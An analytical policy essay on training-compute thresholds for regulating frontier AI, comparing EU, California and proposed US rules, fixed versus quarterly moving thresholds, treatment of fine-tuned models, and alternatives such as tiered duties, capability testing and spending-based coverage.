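At least 15 developers have probably trained a model with 10^25 FLOP or more, counting the 13 known by September 2025 plus Meituan and Moonshot. The EU's law reaches fewer of them, mainly because of where they offer their models. Kumar and Manning note that the EU wouldn't regulate a model that a developer trains and offers only in another jurisdiction, such as China. Aramco, Huawei and ByteDance appear to aim their listed models mainly at their own businesses or home markets, and Inflection AI has stopped training large models. Excluding these four leaves 11 developers.

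Not all of these 11 have to comply yet. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Six of the 11 have released a model above 10^25 FLOP since the rules took effect, based on known or estimated figures: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Moonshot and Meituan. xAI announced Grok 4 a few weeks too early to count, but its later models almost certainly make it the seventh. Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and Zhipu AI would bring the number to 11 if they still offer their older models in Europe in 2027. Both 7 and 11 are within the range of 5 to 15 providers that drafters of the EU's code of practice assumed.

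The Act covers only general-purpose AI, and Kumar and Manning note that it was also unclear whether a video generator like Sora would qualify. This affects the number of models more than the number of developers, since OpenAI and Google have large language models as well.

A developer close to 10^25 FLOP can also respond to the threshold by training slightly less or by keeping its model out of Europe. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7×10^24 FLOP to train, and a developer in that position would give up very little by staying below the threshold. Nothing suggests that EU law influenced the size of V4-Pro, though.

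#### Modified models

Epoch AI counts a fine-tuned version of a model as part of the base model, but warns that a law might count the two separately. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model could therefore raise the legal count well above the world count.

The rules differ in how they treat a company that modifies another company's model. In California, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a startup that lightly adapts another company's model doesn't become one. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is less clear. It adds the original training run to any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a company that did only the fine-tuning could count as a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines set a rough cutoff, under which whoever modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider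 if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

This is already a practical problem at 10^25 FLOP, because anyone can download and adapt Kimi K3, which was trained with about 2.2×10^25 FLOP. No freely downloadable model is known to have been trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, so the problem is still theoretical at that threshold.

#### Models below the line from companies above it

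The number of developers worldwide that have passed 10^26 FLOP is nearly the same as the number covered by law at that threshold. All four developers known to have passed it are American and meet California's revenue test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put the number of frontier labs at roughly five in June. Meta would be the fifth if it has done a training run of this size without disclosing it.

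A count of companies doesn't show how many of their models fall outside these laws. Anthropic is a frontier developer because of its larger models, but most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP, so they don't count as frontier models. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer must apply its safety framework only to its frontier models, so some of the most capable models could be exempt.

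### A threshold that moves every three months

Under the frontier-relative rule that Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator identifies the existing model with the most training compute at the start of each three-month period. Until the next period, extra reporting or transparency duties apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

Applied to the estimates in Epoch AI's dated list, and to the New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra, the rule would have given these thresholds:

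| Quarter starting | Largest model at the start | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0×10^24 |
| April 2025 | Grok-3 | 3.5×10^25 |
| July 2025 | Grok-3 | 3.5×10^25 |
| October 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0×10^25 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^26 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained with 3.3×10^25 FLOP, would have been well above the threshold when it came out in February 2025. If Anthropic had released the same model in April, the rule wouldn't have applied to it, because Grok-3 would have raised the threshold by then. xAI had announced Grok-3 only a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

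Fixing the threshold for a quarter at a time gives developers little warning. A training run can last longer than three months, so a developer may not know at the start whether the rule will apply to the finished model. The regulator could avoid this uncertainty by using the threshold in force on the day training began.

The median forecast of 14 to 16 near-frontier models a year is about four a quarter, a manageable load for a small agency. But Kumar and Manning's 90% interval runs from 6 to 35 a year, so the agency would need to be able to grow quickly. It could also change the fraction to cover only models within half an order of magnitude of the largest, which would lower the median to 6 to 8 a year, or within one and a half orders, which would raise it to 20 to 24.

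#### What the regulator would need to know

A regulator applying a fixed threshold needs only each developer's own compute figure, but one applying a moving threshold also needs an accurate figure for the largest model in the world, which is usually the one outsiders know least about. To get it, the regulator would have to require developers to report their compute in confidence, under common rules about what to count. The rules would have to specify, for example, whether a model's total includes the compute of a larger model that generated some of its training data.

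The regulator would also have to decide whose models can set the threshold. A Chinese developer or a government program could do the largest run without reporting it. If the regulator underestimated the largest run, its threshold would be too low and it would examine more models than it intended. An overestimate would be worse, because the regulator would miss models it should examine. For example, a regulator that believed the 2025 rumor of a 10^27 FLOP run by xAI would have doubled the threshold.

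Publishing the threshold also reveals how much compute the leading developer used, even if the developer kept that secret. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest model's compute and is published as 9.5×10^25 FLOP, anyone can work out that the model took 9.5×10^26. The regulator could round the number, but that would make the rule slightly less precise for models near the threshold.

#### Limiting the effect of one large run

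A regulator could set the threshold at a tenth of the third-largest run instead of a tenth of the largest. In September 2025 the third-largest run was GPT-4.5, at 2.1×10^26 FLOP. The threshold would have been 2.1×10^25 FLOP instead of 5.0×10^25, and 8 developers would have been above it instead of 5. The largest run could then grow tenfold without changing the threshold much. Limiting how much the threshold can rise in one quarter would have a similar effect.

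Developers seem unlikely to manipulate the threshold. To exempt its own 10^26 FLOP models from the rule, a developer would have to do a training run of more than 10^27 FLOP, which would cost at least $1.2 billion in rented chips. The larger model would still be subject to the rule.

### Absolute danger or being first

Kumar and Manning suggest that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute used to train it or from its position relative to the frontier.

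The main argument for a fixed threshold is that a model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when twenty other developers have a similar one. The danger may be greater, because some of those developers will have weaker safeguards. A moving threshold would stop covering such models just as they became common.

The FRONTIER Act's July text is closer to this view. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get from sources other than foundation models, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous ability by showing that a competitor's model already has it.

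The argument, however, supports a falling threshold rather than a fixed one. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 3.3×10^25 in a year and 1.1×10^25 in two. At today's rental prices, the cost would drop over those two years from $120–240 million to about $13–27 million. A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would then miss models with the abilities lawmakers had in mind when they chose it, while covering new models that are far more capable.

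The argument for a moving threshold is that the first model with a new ability is the hardest to assess. Nobody has tested a model like it, and defenders haven't had time to prepare. By the time other developers catch up, the regulator has seen what such models can do. Expert evaluators are also scarce, and under a fixed threshold they would spend more and more of their time on models well behind the frontier.

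Which argument is stronger depends on the harm, so a single threshold can't suit both cybersecurity and biological weapons well. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the leading models to find and fix flaws before most attackers have anything as good, so a head start of several months helps a lot. For biological weapons, a few months is probably too short to develop and distribute new vaccines or other defenses, so older models stay dangerous for longer.

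### Other ways to decide who is covered

#### Raising the threshold by decision

A legislature can start with a fixed threshold and let officials change it. Epoch AI concludes that under any law with a compute threshold, either regulators will have to handle a large number of models or the threshold will have to rise over time.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act takes this approach. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. If the largest training run grew 5x a year, it would grow 25-fold between reviews two years apart.

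The Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, even though the bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. These advances are usually a reason to lower a threshold, because they let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute. The EU can raise or lower its threshold, which is better suited to the problem.

#### Tiers of duties

Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could lighten the duties for less risky models while building more capacity for enforcement. Simple duties, such as registration and incident reporting, cost little per model, so a fixed threshold could work for them even with dozens of developers. Detailed outside testing is expensive, so a regulator could reserve it for models near the frontier. A model that was no longer near the frontier would still have to meet the basic duties.

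The number of developers in the top tier also affects who should do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. This argument would be harder to sustain if the law covered fifty labs.

#### Testing capability

Governments care about what a model can do, so they could measure that directly. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists benchmark scores as one possible measure, along with revenue, uses, and the number of users and parameters. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to measuring capabilities directly, because government evaluators test models before companies use them internally or release them.

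But a test needs a finished or partly trained model, whereas a developer can calculate training compute in advance. Results also vary by test, as they did for Kimi K3, so a law based on the wrong benchmark could easily misclassify a model. Compute is more useful for deciding which models to test, and the test results can then determine which duties apply.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities or the inputs used to develop them. If the center limited training compute, the largest run would grow more slowly, and so would the gap between a fixed threshold and a moving one.

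#### Regulating companies by what they spend

A law could instead cover all the models of any company that spends more than a set amount on developing AI. It would then include Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP. Auditors can also check spending more easily than outsiders can estimate compute. The FRONTIER Act uses spending only to sort developers that have already passed 10^26 FLOP, so a company that spent $10 billion without a training run that large would not be covered.

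A spending rule has the opposite weakness to a compute rule, because it would cover companies that spend heavily on harmless systems, such as those that recommend videos, unless lawmakers defined the spending narrowly. Both kinds of rule would miss a small company with unusually good methods, such as Magic, whose training run of about 1.5×10^23 FLOP would cost roughly $200,000 to $400,000 in rented chips, not counting experiments.

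A spending threshold also covers more companies as the industry grows. Z.ai spent $216 million in a year on research compute, so three years at that rate would come to about $650 million, below the $1 billion needed for the FRONTIER Act's large tier. If its spending tripled every year, the total would pass $1 billion early in the third year.
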